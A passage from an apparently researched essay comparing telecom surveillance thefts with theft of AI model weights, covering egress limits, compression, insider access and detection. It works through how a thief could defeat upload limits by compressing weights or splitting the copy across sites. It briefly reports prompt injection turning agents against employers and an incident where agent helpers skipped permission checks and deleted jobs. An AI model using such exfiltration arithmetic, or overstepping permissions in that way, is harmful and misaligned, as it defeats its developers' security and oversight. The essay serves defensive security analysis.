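| Target list | 150 kilobytes | About a hundredth of a second | 1.2 seconds |
| Call records of 20 chosen people | 3.6 megabytes | 0.3 seconds | 29 seconds |
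| Key file | 864 megabytes | 69 seconds | 1.9 hours |
| Model weights | 1 terabyte | 22 hours | 93 days |
| All the call records | 18 terabytes | 17 days | 4.6 years |

The full archive of call records is 18 times larger than the model weights, but size protects either one only if somebody restricts outgoing data. The criminals who stole from AT&T took about 50 billion records, which would come to 5 terabytes at the record size assumed here, or five times the size of the weights. They took the records from a cloud service built to send its customers large amounts of data.

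### What a part is worth

A spy rarely needs all the call records. The Soft Cell hackers wanted those of around 20 people at one carrier, and a thief who can search the billing system can copy only the records he wants, even if the carrier has 100 million customers, as in this example. Part of the subscriber key file is also useful, since 1% of it is 270,000 working keys. Part of a wiretap target list is less useful, because an agent who isn't on it could be on the missing part, but the full list is only 150 kilobytes, so a thief would have no reason to leave any of it behind.

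A thief with 1% of the weights, or 10 gigabytes, can't run the model, because if even one layer is missing, the later layers get the wrong inputs. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) assume that a partial theft is far less valuable than a complete one. That is surely right for a small part, but a thief with 95% of the file and plenty of computing power might be able to train a replacement for the rest. If defenders interrupt the theft at 50%, a weights thief has probably wasted most of the effort, whereas a call-record thief can still use the records already taken.

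Some weights are small enough to steal quickly. A company can adapt an openly available model by training an add-on of perhaps 100 megabytes, which contains everything private about its version. At 100 megabits a second, an attacker could copy the add-on in 8 seconds.

### What an egress limit can hold back

An egress limit is a cap on how much data may leave a protected network in a given time. It is useful because it doesn't depend on knowing how the thief got in. As Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) point out in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, if only 10 gigabytes leave a data center, nobody can have stolen more than that.

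The last column of the table applies a limit of 1 megabit a second. At that rate, copying out the weights takes three months instead of a day, but the target list still takes only about a second. A carrier can't protect the list by tightening the limit further, because its systems have to send out far more data than the list contains. A single tapped phone call, which the intercept system must deliver to the police, can be bigger than the whole list.

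The key file is similar. Each time a phone authenticates, the subscriber database sends about 80 bytes. If 27 million phones each authenticate ten times a day, the database sends 21.6 gigabytes daily, 25 times the size of the key file. A limit on outbound data just high enough to allow that traffic would let an attacker copy all the keys in about an hour.

The useful number is the asset's size divided by the traffic that has to leave in normal operation. This ratio is tiny for keys and target lists but might be large for weights, and Ryan Greenblatt built a proposal on this in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024). He thought a developer might be able to cap uploads so tightly that a thief in full control of its servers still couldn't get the model out over the network. He gave about a 25% chance that this would work fairly cheaply, and about 60% that restricting uploads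 and compressing the model's output would at least be a useful line of defense.

Anthropic adopted a first version of limits on how fast data can leave its systems in May 2025. *Activating ASL-3 protections* calls these controls "preliminary" and says Anthropic expects the limits eventually to be low enough to make it very difficult to remove the weights before anyone notices. In February 2026 Anthropic claimed less for its existing controls, writing that they made large-scale theft slower and easier to detect. Neither description gives the rate. A side benefit of the work was that the company had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why.

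### Customers set a floor

A developer can't set the limit on outgoing data below what its customers need to receive. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, a post accompanying the paper by Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, guesses that OpenAI produces about 1 terabyte of text a day and that a frontier model is about the same size. If all that text left through one exit, a limit just high enough to let it through would also let a thief take the model in about a day. A reader of the post estimated 1 to 10 terabytes of output per data center per day, and the same range for the size of a model, which again gives about a day. These are rough guesses from public hints, but a day would be little protection. For comparison, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats weights that a thief could steal in 10 hours as clearly not secure.

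One day is the worst case, but a thief who used the whole allowance would cut off every customer, and someone would notice. A quieter thief would use only the spare capacity. If normal traffic is 1 terabyte a day and the limit is 1.2 terabytes to allow for busy periods, the thief could use the spare 200 gigabytes a day to take the model out in five days. The thief could also try to hide the data inside ordinary replies, but developers can make this harder by checking whether the model would have produced the replies that leave.

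Greenblatt had hoped for a much higher ratio of weights to output. He imagined a GPT-6 with 100 terabytes of weights that wrote a short book for every person on earth, and calculated that the books might compress to 10 terabytes, assuming 0.1 bits for each fragment of text. A small experiment in an appendix to his post got below 1 bit but made 0.1 look unlikely without further measures, and at 1 bit the books would be as big as the model. Anthropic's weights are also much smaller than those of the model he imagined. Greenblatt later added that the trend toward smaller models made his idea somewhat less compelling, but that newer models do much of their reasoning in text that users don't need to see, so that text doesn't have to be sent out.

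### Both sides can compress

The developer can lower the floor on outbound data by compressing its model's output. If a weaker model outside the protected network can predict most of a reply, the developer only has to send the parts the weaker model would get wrong. On real chatbot conversations, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues shrank the text to 18% of its size with an ordinary open model as the predictor, and to 9% after training the predictor on the topic, which extends the one day of protection to 11 days.

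The paper also tests a much more extreme method, in which the weak model asks ten yes-or-no questions and uses the strong model's answers to correct its own work. Counting only test questions the strong model could answer, this repaired 23% to 72% of the weak model's mistakes on easier tests and 7% to 38% on harder ones. However, the weak model did nearly as well on several tests when it answered its own yes-or-no questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, it repaired 7.9% of its mistakes with the strong model's help and 6.5% without. Customers who pay for the strong model would be unlikely to accept results this poor.

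The thief can compress the model too, and the compressed version doesn't need to run well, or at all, until after the theft. Brown and colleagues compressed a model with 1.5 billion weights from 16 bits per weight to 1.15, then repaired it with a little more training. Its score on a multiple-choice knowledge test fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%. The paper describes the compression as 16-fold, though 16 divided by 1.15 is about 14.

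The evidence for larger models is weaker. Compressing a model with 7 billion weights to about 1.5 bits per weight cut its score from 70.5% to 48.5%, which halved its lead over guessing, although the team gave it only a twentieth as much repair training. The paper also suggests that a 70-billion-weight model might shrink 160-fold, but this is based on how closely the compressed numbers matched the originals, and the team didn't test what the model could still do. However, a state could pay for far more repair training than an academic team.

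If compression to 1.15 bits per weight worked on the trillion-weight model in the table, the file would shrink from 1 terabyte to 144 gigabytes, and copying it out under the 1-megabit limit would take 13 days instead of 93. For the developer that had lengthened the theft from one day to 11 by compressing its text, the time would fall back to a day and a half. Training a model to resist compression doesn't help much, since Brown and colleagues made their model only 3% to 10% harder to compress.

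### A patient thief

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) sorts thefts by speed. The fastest are over before anyone can react. A theft that takes days or weeks gives defenders time to intervene, and one that takes months or years may deliver a model that is no longer worth having. An egress limit therefore helps mainly by slowing a theft, and its value depends on how the developer uses the extra time.

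A state can wait 93 days to finish stealing a model's weights, and might wait a year. But a frontier model may be its developer's best for only a few months, so a thief who needs three months gets a model that is nearly out of date. Carriers don't have this advantage, because newer subscriber keys don't make a stolen one less useful.

Developers could also change the numbers in the file from time to time, without changing how the model behaves, so that pieces stolen in different weeks wouldn't fit together. Brown and colleagues tried this and found that they could easily undo the change for a single layer, but that reassembling a whole model was much harder.

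### Limits without customers

An egress limit works best for a model that a developer keeps for itself. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft set of requirements for stopping the most capable states. Its main case is a company close to automating its own AI research. The weights sit in isolated "weight enclaves", each inside one building, and hardware limits how much data can leave. Larger transfers must travel on encrypted disks. The surrounding network has no outside connection, so the company couldn't serve the model to the public from it.

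The draft states that the cap works only if the model is much larger than the output that has to cross the boundary. Internal use may produce too much output for that. The post on text compression estimates that about 20 people working on AI safety, together with their AI agents, produce 5 gigabytes of output a week. A company with 2,000 people working the same way would produce about 70 gigabytes a day, enough to move a 1-terabyte model out in two weeks. Thiergart and colleagues would reduce the output crossing the boundary by processing results inside the enclave and sending out only what people need.

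Enclaves make training much harder, because developers increasingly want to train one model across several sites, and enclaves at different sites can't be directly connected. The draft acknowledges that such training may be infeasible and offers daily exchanges of disks as a speculative alternative. A cap on network traffic also doesn't stop someone from walking out with a disk.

### How many copies there are

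A carrier usually keeps its wiretap system, call records and subscriber keys in only a few places, although some carriers copy the list of wiretap targets to every interception point. A spy who wants to cover a whole country has to break into each carrier separately, unless the carriers share a supplier, as Gemalto's customers did.

Weights are stored in many more places. In February 2026 Anthropic offered Opus 4.6 directly and through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. If each copy of a model fills 25 chips, 100,000 chips could hold 4,000 copies in memory. Backups, which RAND recommends making regularly, add to the total. Machines in one data center share the same defenses, so a thief has fewer independent chances than there are copies, but can pick the least protected site.

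Extra sites also weaken egress limits. A thief who gets into ten sites can take a different tenth of the file from each, which cuts the 93 days to about nine. A developer that sets limits site by site may therefore allow too much data out in total, even if each limit would be safe on its own.

"Single point of access" therefore fairly describes one carrier's target list or subscriber database, but it is misleading for model weights. One successful intrusion can yield the whole model, and breaking into a second site would add nothing, but the phrase may wrongly suggest that the developer has only one place to guard. A carrier could solve much of its problem by moving its target list into a single well-protected system, whereas a developer that sells its model through several clouds has to protect every copy equally well.

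## The people and suppliers who hold privileged access

Even if a carrier keeps its list of wiretap targets in one well-protected system, its staff have to open that system whenever a wiretap order arrives, though probably only a few of them can. The group that can reach a frontier model's weights is harder to count because it includes employees of other companies and, increasingly, AI agents.

### Who can start a tap

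Under CALEA, only an employee of the carrier can switch on a tap inside its network; police can't do it themselves. FCC rules require each carrier to put a senior officer or employee in charge of this, give police a way to reach that person at any hour, and file its procedures with the FCC. Before starting a tap, staff need legal authorization and the carrier's own approval.

Someone at the carrier must then sign a record of the tap. The record lists the phone number, the start time, the type of interception, the officer who presented the order, the person who signed the order and the employee who oversaw the work. The rule also covers unauthorized taps, but an employee who runs one is unlikely to document it. If the carrier discovers illegal surveillance on its premises, it must tell the affected law enforcement agencies.

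These rules make clear who is answerable for each tap, but they do less to prevent misuse. They don't limit how many employees may handle taps or require background checks, and one employee is enough to start a tap. They also don't require a record when an employee looks through the target list without starting a tap, although the carrier's software may log it. A foreign intelligence service would want to recruit such an employee to learn whether its agents are being tapped.

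### Outside firms and equipment makers

A small carrier may get too few wiretap orders to justify a specialist team. In 2006 the FCC confirmed that carriers could hire outside firms, known as trusted third parties, to receive and check orders, set up taps and deliver the data, though the carrier remains legally responsible. These firms' staff probably know the job better than a rural phone company's only compliance clerk. But a firm that works for 50 carriers may hold 50 lists of wiretap targets, which makes it more attractive to hackers than any one of its customers. Schneier's early guess that Salt Typhoon had come through an intermediary was reasonable, but it was wrong for the carriers the FBI described.

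Equipment makers often have access too, because carriers rely on them for repairs and updates. In April 2021 the Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant* described a confidential report that the consultancy Capgemini had written for the carrier KPN in 2010. According to the newspaper, the report found that staff at Huawei, KPN's Chinese supplier, could listen to any KPN mobile number, including from China, and could see which numbers the Dutch authorities were tapping. Huawei denied wrongdoing, and KPN said it had never found that Huawei had taken customer data. A KPN list of trusted employees would have left out some of the people with the most access.

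### Telecom Italia

In the 2000s, the security department of Telecom Italia, Italy's largest phone company, spied on people for years. The department's head was Giuliano Tavaroli, a former officer of the Carabinieri, Italy's military police. Police arrested him in September 2006, along with the private detective Emanuele Cipriani and others. Prosecutors said the group had compiled illegal files on more than 4,000 people, including politicians, businesspeople, journalists and footballers.

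The group seems to have compiled the files mostly by methods simpler than wiretapping, though newspapers at first called the affair a wiretapping scandal. It used call records from the company's systems and bought confidential information from corrupt officials with access to state databases. Italian press reports described an internal fraud-detection tool, Radar, that let users search call records without leaving a trace. The department also had a team of hackers, led by Fabio Ghioni, that broke into journalists' computers.

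Tavaroli accepted a plea deal in 2010 for a sentence of four years and two months. Prosecutors had also accused Marco Mancini, a senior officer in Italy's military intelligence service, but the judge ended his case on grounds of state secrecy. In 2013 a Milan court sentenced the company's former chairman, Marco Tronchetti Provera, to 20 months in a related case about stolen data, but higher courts later cleared him.

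The FCC's rules might not have stopped the spying at Telecom Italia. They rely on a trustworthy senior person to supervise everyone else, and Telecom Italia's head of security was involved in the spying. Most of it also involved call records, and far more employees can access those than can start a wiretap.

### Who can reach model weights

Researchers need access to weights to retrain a model or study what happens inside it. Infrastructure engineers move weights between computers and keep the service running. Cloud companies' technicians repair the machines that hold the weights. No developer publishes a count of all these people. Even an accurate list of current access holders would omit other employees who can request temporary access.

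AI agents make it even harder to count who has privileged access. An agent often works with the permissions of the employee who started it, and one employee can run many agents at once. The Next Web reported that by August 2026 Claude was writing a large majority of the code going into Anthropic's production systems.

People don't supervise these agents very closely. In February, Anthropic reported that most of its staff automatically approved code changes and simple commands. They reviewed other commands, but they could miss a malicious one even if it was crudely disguised, probably because they had seen so few. The company therefore had a second model check at least 10% of code edits and commands for over 90% of employees. It flagged about 10,000 items a week, and after further automatic filtering a researcher read roughly 20 transcripts. In one test, the second model caught 91% of 187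 staged attacks, but it can't catch attacks in activity it doesn't check.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an incident in which an employee whose AI use the company wasn't logging or monitoring gave an agent an open-ended task on a computer cluster with very sensitive resources. Following old instructions, the agent started helper agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic thinks the helper made a mistake, and has added controls that would very likely have prevented it, but its monitoring still doesn't cover everyone who uses sensitive clusters.

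A foreign intelligence service may be able to plant instructions in a web page or code that an AI agent reads. If the agent obeys, the service can use an employee's permissions without recruiting the employee. In a follow-up letter, the office of US Rep. Casar complained that Anthropic had not fully answered a question about which internal systems a compromised model could reach. Anthropic plans to log all its critical AI development and use AI to look for suspicious behavior by both staff and agents. Mowshowitz thought in August that Anthropic was not close to meeting all of its goals of this kind.

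### What the access controls stop

Anthropic has several controls meant to keep one dishonest employee, or one stolen login, from being enough to take the weights.

| Control | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Two-person approval | One employee getting access alone | Two people working together, or an approver who doesn't check |
| Hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts | A thief using a stolen session for days | An employee who can simply log in again |
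| Approved devices | A thief logging in from their own laptop | Malware on an approved laptop, or its dishonest owner |
| Approved network locations | A thief using stolen credentials from outside | An intruder already inside the network |

The hourly limit matters most against outsiders. At 100 megabits a second, a thief could copy 45 gigabytes in an hour, or 4.5% of the 1-terabyte model in the earlier example, and would need 22 more sessions to finish. A dishonest employee would only have to use their hardware security key again every hour to continue.

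Two-person approval is the only control in the table aimed mainly at staff, and it goes further than the FCC's rules for wiretaps. But the approver sees only the request, and a recruited researcher can request access for a real experiment, which an honest colleague would have every reason to approve. Approvers may also get careless, as Anthropic's staff did with their agents' commands, if nearly every request they see is harmless. The control works much better if someone also checks what the researcher did after getting access.

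### The argument over "sophisticated insiders"

Some managers and technicians at Amazon, Google and Microsoft can physically reach machines with Claude's weights in memory, and they may never need an Anthropic login to do so. This has led to a dispute about whom Anthropic promises to stop.

The dispute is over the phrase "systems that process model weights" in Anthropic's definition of the "sophisticated insiders" it excludes from its claim to be well protected. Critics say that, read literally, the definition includes many people at the cloud companies, some of which compete with Anthropic. If it does, the exclusion is much wider than most readers would guess. If it doesn't, Anthropic is claiming to be well protected against those people, and the critics doubt that it is.

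Defenders of Anthropic reply that the company meant people authorized to access the weights themselves, most of whom work at Anthropic. On this reading, Anthropic does claim to stop a data center employee who lacks that authorization. But the definition doesn't match this reading, and at least one defender couldn't explain its wording.

The two sides also disagree about the hardware. Amazon says its Nitro system gives its staff no way to read customers' data, and NCC Group, a security company that reviewed the design, found no gaps in that claim. The critics answer that attackers with unlimited time alone with a machine have a long record of defeating such protections. Both could be right, since Nitro may well stop a lone technician with a few minutes at a rack, while a team with an executive's backing could remove the machine and take it apart.

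The definition matters less than it may seem for judging the threat from states. Under either reading, Anthropic's promise does not cover an attack by a technician whom Chinese intelligence recruited to target the company, because the promise excludes attacks by states, including those that work by compromising insiders.

### Contractors with a key to Mythos

The contractors who got an API key to Mythos Preview in April 2026 worked for a different kind of supplier, a data-labeling company. AI developers pay these companies to have people write prompts and rate a model's answers. The contractors exploited a flaw in the platform they used for this work.

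They could send text to Mythos and read its replies, as a customer can, until Anthropic closed the route, but they never had the model's weights. The company said nobody had taken weights or customer data or entered its core networks. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* covers what may be the same incident and says it may have exposed several of Anthropic's models. Readers could easily take that to mean the model files were stolen.

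Access of this kind can still be valuable. The contractors' access to Mythos lacked the filters that block dangerous biology questions. Anthropic treats about 10,000 transcripts as enough for a successful distillation attack, and a script sending one request every two minutes would collect that many in two weeks. No public evidence shows that the contractors tried this.

The incident also shows how little Anthropic knew about some of the people using its models. The company learned of it from an outsider. About 50,000 people had access through its human feedback platforms, and only the suppliers had vetted them. Anthropic admitted that before April a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of these suppliers, according to The Next Web. A spy hired this way couldn't have copied the weights, but could have used the models with fewer restrictions than the public faces.

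### Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019, used ordinary staff access to take trade secrets. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of them to his personal cloud account, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. While at Google, he also discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founded another.

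The March 2024 indictment described simple methods. Ding allegedly pasted material into a notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them. While he was in China, a colleague allegedly scanned his badge at a Google building to make it seem that he was at work.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions for lack of evidence that Ding intended or knew that he would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The judge described the thefts as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*).

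Each of the remaining counts carried up to ten years. On September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

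The case is not a proven example of state espionage, and the secrets prosecutors described were designs and software rather than model weights. It is more useful as evidence about ordinary insiders. If someone whose thefts were "feeble" could take documents for about a year, a trained spy with the same access could presumably have done better. Weights would have been harder to take, because a terabyte of data can't be pasted into a notes app. The court's sentence also suggests that the law is a modest deterrent when prosecutors can't prove a link to a foreign government.

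### How small should the group be?

Giving fewer people access, as is usually advised, makes vetting and monitoring easier. But a foreign service that would have spread its recruiting effort over 100 people can then put five times as much into each of 20. The table uses invented chances of recruitment to show how much this might matter, and assumes that each person decides independently.

| People with access | Chance of recruiting each one | At least one recruited | At least two recruited |
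|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 63% | 26% |
| 20 | 1% | 18% | 1.7% |
| 20 | 5% | 64% | 26% |

Cutting the number of people with access from 100 to 20 helps a lot if each person is no easier to recruit, especially when a theft takes two people. It achieves nothing if an intelligence service can put five times the effort into each person and make them five times as likely to agree. The real effect is probably somewhere in between. Someone who would refuse $100,000 to betray their employer might also refuse $500,000, and a developer can vet and watch 20 people much more thoroughly than 100. But every approach risks a report to the employer, and a service with only 20 people to approach takes that risk less often.

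Secrecy also makes misuse harder to notice, especially with wiretaps, because colleagues need to know what normal use looks like. American law generally forbids carrier staff to reveal that a tap exists, so an employee who sees an unfamiliar number on the target list can't ask around, and may not be able to tell a false tap from a very secret real one. An AI researcher who sees a colleague copying model weights at midnight can at least ask the colleague for an explanation.

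A developer can reduce this problem by separating access to the weights from access to the log of who has used them. Twenty people might be able to copy the file, while a security team outside that group reviews a log that none of the 20 can edit. Carriers could do the same with a log of who has viewed the wiretap target list, as long as the log omits the targeted phone numbers. The reviewers shouldn't all report to the same boss, however, because the company could then depend on someone like Tavaroli.

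## Whether a theft is noticed afterwards

A log of who opened a sensitive file is useful only if it still exists when someone checks it. Vodafone Greece's switches, the computers that connect calls, kept logs of operators' commands for five days. Intruders had been in those switches for about seven months before anyone noticed. Some victims of other thefts have noticed within days.

### Why copying is hard to see

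A carrier still has its call records after someone copies them, so billing continues as normal and nothing is missing. The carrier can discover the theft only through a side effect, such as a login at an odd hour, a burst of outgoing traffic or a fault the intruder caused.

Thieves who log in with stolen passwords avoid many of these side effects. The thieves who took AT&T's records looked like an ordinary customer to the cloud service. The service may log such a login, but the entry looks like all the others, so somebody can spot it only by knowing what the account's real user normally does.

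Companies also delete logs on a schedule to save space, and an intruder with enough control can delete them sooner. If a company keeps logs for 90 days and finds an intruder who has been inside for a year, it can review only the last 90 days of the intrusion and may miss copying that happened earlier.

Misuse of a wiretap system is also hard to notice because the system is designed to hide taps from the person on the phone, who would otherwise stop talking, and from most of the carrier's staff. An intruder who takes over the tapping function gets the same concealment. A customer whose SIM card has been cloned may lose service and complain, but the tap on the Greek prime minister's phone caused no disruption for him to report.

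### Vodafone Greece

*The Athens Affair*, by the computer scientists Prevelakis and Spinellis (IEEE Spectrum, July 2007), gives a detailed account of the Greek case. It draws on hundreds of pages of testimony to a Greek parliamentary committee.

Starting in August 2004, someone tapped about 100 phones on the network of Vodafone Greece, the country's largest mobile carrier. The targets included Prime Minister Costas Karamanlis and his wife, the ministers of defense, foreign affairs and justice, the mayor of Athens and Greece's EU commissioner. The intruders also tapped senior civil servants, the navy's general staff, peace activists and an employee of the US embassy.

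Vodafone's switches came from the Swedish company Ericsson, whose wiretapping system had two parts. Software inside the switch copied a call to a second line. Separate management software recorded each court order that the carrier's staff entered. An audit could compare the taps with these records and reveal any tap without a matching order.

An upgrade in early 2003 had put the copying software for tapping phones into Vodafone's switches, but the company hadn't bought the management software normally used to run it. In the days before the Athens Olympics, the intruders installed their own software in three switching centers and used it to run the copying function directly. When a tapped phone made or received a call, the switch sent a copy to one of at least 14 "shadow" phones that the intruders had registered that summer.

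The intruders' program had about 6,500 lines of code. They designed it to store the tapped phone numbers in its own area of memory, stay off the lists of running programs that technicians could call up, and let the intruders switch off the log of their commands.

Prevelakis and Spinellis think the missing management software helped the intruders escape notice, but it isn't clear that buying it would have exposed them. The software's audit checks court orders against the switch's official register of taps, and the intruders kept their numbers out of that register. The lack of the software may have mattered more because it left nobody at Vodafone with a reason to look at the tapping function.

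On January 24, 2005, the intruders updated their program and accidentally interfered with text messages from another carrier. The messages went undelivered, the switch automatically produced a failure report, and Vodafone asked Ericsson to find the fault. Ericsson's investigators examined snapshots of the switch's memory, which the system saves regularly so that it can recover from a breakdown. They found the list of tapped numbers there, and then the program itself. Ericsson told Vodafone on March 4.

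Nobody in Athens had been looking for spies, and if the intruders had tested their update more carefully, they might have gone on listening for much longer. The article recalls a similar case from 1986, in which Clifford Stoll, a network administrator in California, looked into a 75-cent accounting error and then spent ten months tracking down a hacker who was selling secrets to the KGB.

Vodafone could have found the taps sooner from its own call records. Each tapped call set off a simultaneous call to a shadow phone, and a statistical analysis might have picked up the pattern. Prevelakis and Spinellis point out that phone companies already ran such analyses for marketing.

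### What Vodafone lost

Vodafone's technicians isolated the program on March 7, and the next day the chief executive, Giorgos Koronias, ordered them to remove it. This stopped the tapping but probably also warned the intruders. If the program had kept running, the police might have located the shadow phones by their radio signals. However, the intruders may already have known they had been discovered. According to the article's timeline, the shadow phones made no calls after March 4, the day of Ericsson's warning. This is weak evidence, because the phones mostly received calls.

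Most of the other evidence was gone within months:

- The five days of command logs covered about 2% of the intrusion. Vodafone kept them so briefly because billing data needed the same disk space.
- On February 11, while Ericsson was still investigating, a software upgrade erased the intruders' program from one of the switching centers.
- In July, another upgrade wiped the access logs on two of the three servers that staff used to reach the switches. Company policy required backups, but nobody had kept any.
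- Vodafone destroyed the visitor books for the period when the texts failed, because their six-month retention period had run out. According to a state report, the last person to access the switch before the failure had a visitor's badge.

The police didn't seize any equipment, apparently because they feared disrupting the phone network. Costas Tsalikidis, Vodafone's head of network planning, died in an apparent suicide on March 9, the day before Koronias told the prime minister's office about the taps. Nobody has established a connection. Suspicion also fell on Intracom, a Greek company that wrote much of Ericsson's switch software, and on American intelligence. In December 2006, the Greek communications privacy authority fined Vodafone €76 million.

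Investigators still learned from old memory snapshots which phones the intruders had tapped, and when and with whom the owners had spoken. But they never found a recording, so nobody knows how many of the calls anyone recorded or listened to. When the article appeared, nobody knew who was responsible either.

Steven Bellovin, a wiretapping researcher, argued in *The Greek Cellphone Tapping Scandal* (2007) that everyone who designs or runs a system should care about logging, because the useful logs in the Greek case weren't necessarily meant for security. Spinellis wrote in *A Phone Exchange Rootkit* that logging and process were both badly lacking.

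### T-Mobile in 2024

T-Mobile's experience with Salt Typhoon shows that a carrier can catch a skilled intruder early. The company started hunting for the group on its network in the summer of 2024 and found nothing for months. Its security chief, Jeff Simon, told Cybersecurity Dive that routine monitoring then detected suspicious activity on some routers within a "single-digit number of days" after it began. T-Mobile noticed unauthorized users running commands on network devices, according to Axios' *T-Mobile says it stopped hackers from breaching systems* (2024).

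Bloomberg reported the details in August 2026, and PhoneArena summarizes them. T-Mobile's staff had noticed that a router in a California data center seemed to be communicating suspiciously with another T-Mobile device. When they checked the router, it was switched off. Simon had it removed anyway. The team kept searching and traced the traffic to another provider's router in Chicago, which someone had disguised as the one in California.

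The device at the other end was in Bellevue, Washington, near T-Mobile's headquarters. Simon and his colleagues raced there on a November night, according to the opening of Bloomberg's story, as posted on OODA Loop. SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026) reports that the group had four people. They cut the cable with scissors.

T-Mobile caught an intrusion before it became a theft. Simon said the intruders had tried to reach less than 1% of the company's routers, and T-Mobile maintains that they got no sensitive customer data. Catching the intrusion early doesn't show that T-Mobile would have noticed a theft afterwards.

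The account also comes almost entirely from T-Mobile. In November 2024, *An Update on Recent Cyberattacks Targeting the US Wireless Companies* (Simon, 2024) stated that the company couldn't definitively identify the attacker. Two years later, T-Mobile listed the incident in a security report as an attempted intrusion by Salt Typhoon. *T-Mobile revela cómo contuvo a Salt Typhoon* (TeleSemana, 2026) notes that the report gives too little technical detail for outsiders to verify how far the intrusion went.

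Simon took the months of fruitless searching as evidence that nobody had broken in earlier. He may be right, since the company had help from outside experts and government intelligence. But he also said that the intruders exploited no software flaw and did things that most companies probably weren't thinking of. The same search could have missed an earlier intruder who used another unfamiliar method.

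T-Mobile had advantages that most victims lack. It knew which hackers to look for because they had already stolen from other carriers. Its network was newer than those carriers' networks and confined to the United States. It had also spent heavily on security after eight publicly acknowledged breaches between 2018 and early 2023. Most of its employees no longer know their own passwords, which are 128 random characters long and change every week, so they can't enter them on a fake login page.

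When T-Mobile cut the cable, it did roughly what Prevelakis and Spinellis criticized Vodafone for doing. Its staff later restarted the router in isolation, but by then it was too late to learn about the attackers. However, T-Mobile's intruders hadn't yet taken anything valuable, so stopping them mattered more than studying them. Vodafone's intruders had already been listening for seven months, and a few more days would probably have added little to the damage.

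### How long intruders stayed

| Case | Time before discovery | Who noticed, and how |
|---|---|---|
| T-Mobile, 2024 | Under 10 days | Its own staff saw unauthorized commands on routers |
| Contractors' access to Mythos Preview, 2026 (no weights taken) | About two weeks | An outsider told Anthropic |
| AT&T's call records, 2024 | Under three weeks | AT&T learned that a hacker was claiming to have them |
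| Vodafone Greece, 2004–2005 | About seven months | Ericsson, while investigating undelivered texts |
| Largest US carriers, Salt Typhoon | More than a year | Microsoft spotted the hackers |
| Operation Soft Cell, found in 2018 | At least two years | A carrier asked Cybereason to investigate an intrusion |
| Subscriber keys, GCHQ and the NSA, 2010–2011 | Four to five years until publication | Edward Snowden leaked documents |

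The figure for the largest US carriers comes from a November 2024 New York Times report, which IEEE ComSoc's *WSJ* (2024) quotes. The newspaper also reported that the hackers had obtained a nearly complete list of the phone numbers the Justice Department was monitoring. The FBI confirmed only that the hackers had reached the wiretap systems. If the newspaper was right, China may have been able to check its agents' numbers against the list for months before American investigators knew of the theft.

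Two of the three quickest discoveries depended on someone disclosing the theft. The criminals who stole AT&T's data wanted a ransom, so they had to reveal that they had it, which a spy would avoid. In the four slowest cases, the intruders had strong reasons to stay hidden.

The table can't give a typical dwell time because it leaves out undiscovered thefts, which skews it toward short stays. Suppose hackers break into 100 companies this year, and half the victims find out after one year and the other half after ten. A table drawn up five years from now would contain only the first 50 cases, with an average dwell time of one year, when the true average is 5.5 years.

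Very short intrusions are also missing from the public record. Simon of T-Mobile wrote that companies like his face hundreds and sometimes thousands of attempted attacks a day, and they have little reason to announce the ones they stop. T-Mobile published its account partly to correct news reports that the hackers had succeeded.

### What a theft of weights could leave behind

A terabyte of weights that leaves in one day should stand out on a traffic graph, even where no egress limit stops it.

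A slow theft is harder to notice. Suppose a developer sends its customers about 1 terabyte of replies a day, and the total varies by 5%, or 50 gigabytes, from day to day. A thief who takes 10 gigabytes a day won't stand out and will have a 1-terabyte model after 100 days. The developer could catch this by comparing the size of the replies its model produced with the amount of data that left, which would differ by 10 gigabytes every day. Clifford Stoll discovered a hacker in 1986 by investigating a much smaller mismatch, a 75-cent discrepancy in his laboratory's computer accounts.

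The comparison works only if the thief can't falsify either figure. Prevelakis and Spinellis recommended keeping records on a separate monitoring computer with its own software, so that an intruder in the main system couldn't alter them.

Access logs are of limited use for detecting the theft of weights. Every computer that starts serving a model has to load the weights first, so the file's log is full of legitimate reads. A thief who uses an account that normally loads the model adds one more read that looks like the others. A log of only the requests made by people is much shorter and easier to review, and the developer could keep it for years because text logs take up far less storage than a model.

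An informant might reveal a theft that doesn't show up in the logs. Gemalto publicly linked the attacks it saw in 2010 to GCHQ and the NSA only after Snowden's leak. A friendly intelligence agency could also see stolen data arrive on a foreign server. T-Mobile's partners searched their own intelligence for data coming out of carriers' networks. But a developer can't count on such a tip, and an agency might keep quiet to protect its source.

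### Tracing a published model

If someone releases a model based on stolen weights, the developer can test whether it was derived from their own. Training starts from random numbers, so two models trained separately end up with unrelated weights even if they have the same design. Further training usually changes a stolen model's weights only slightly. The simplest fingerprinting test therefore measures how closely the weights at the same positions in the two models match.

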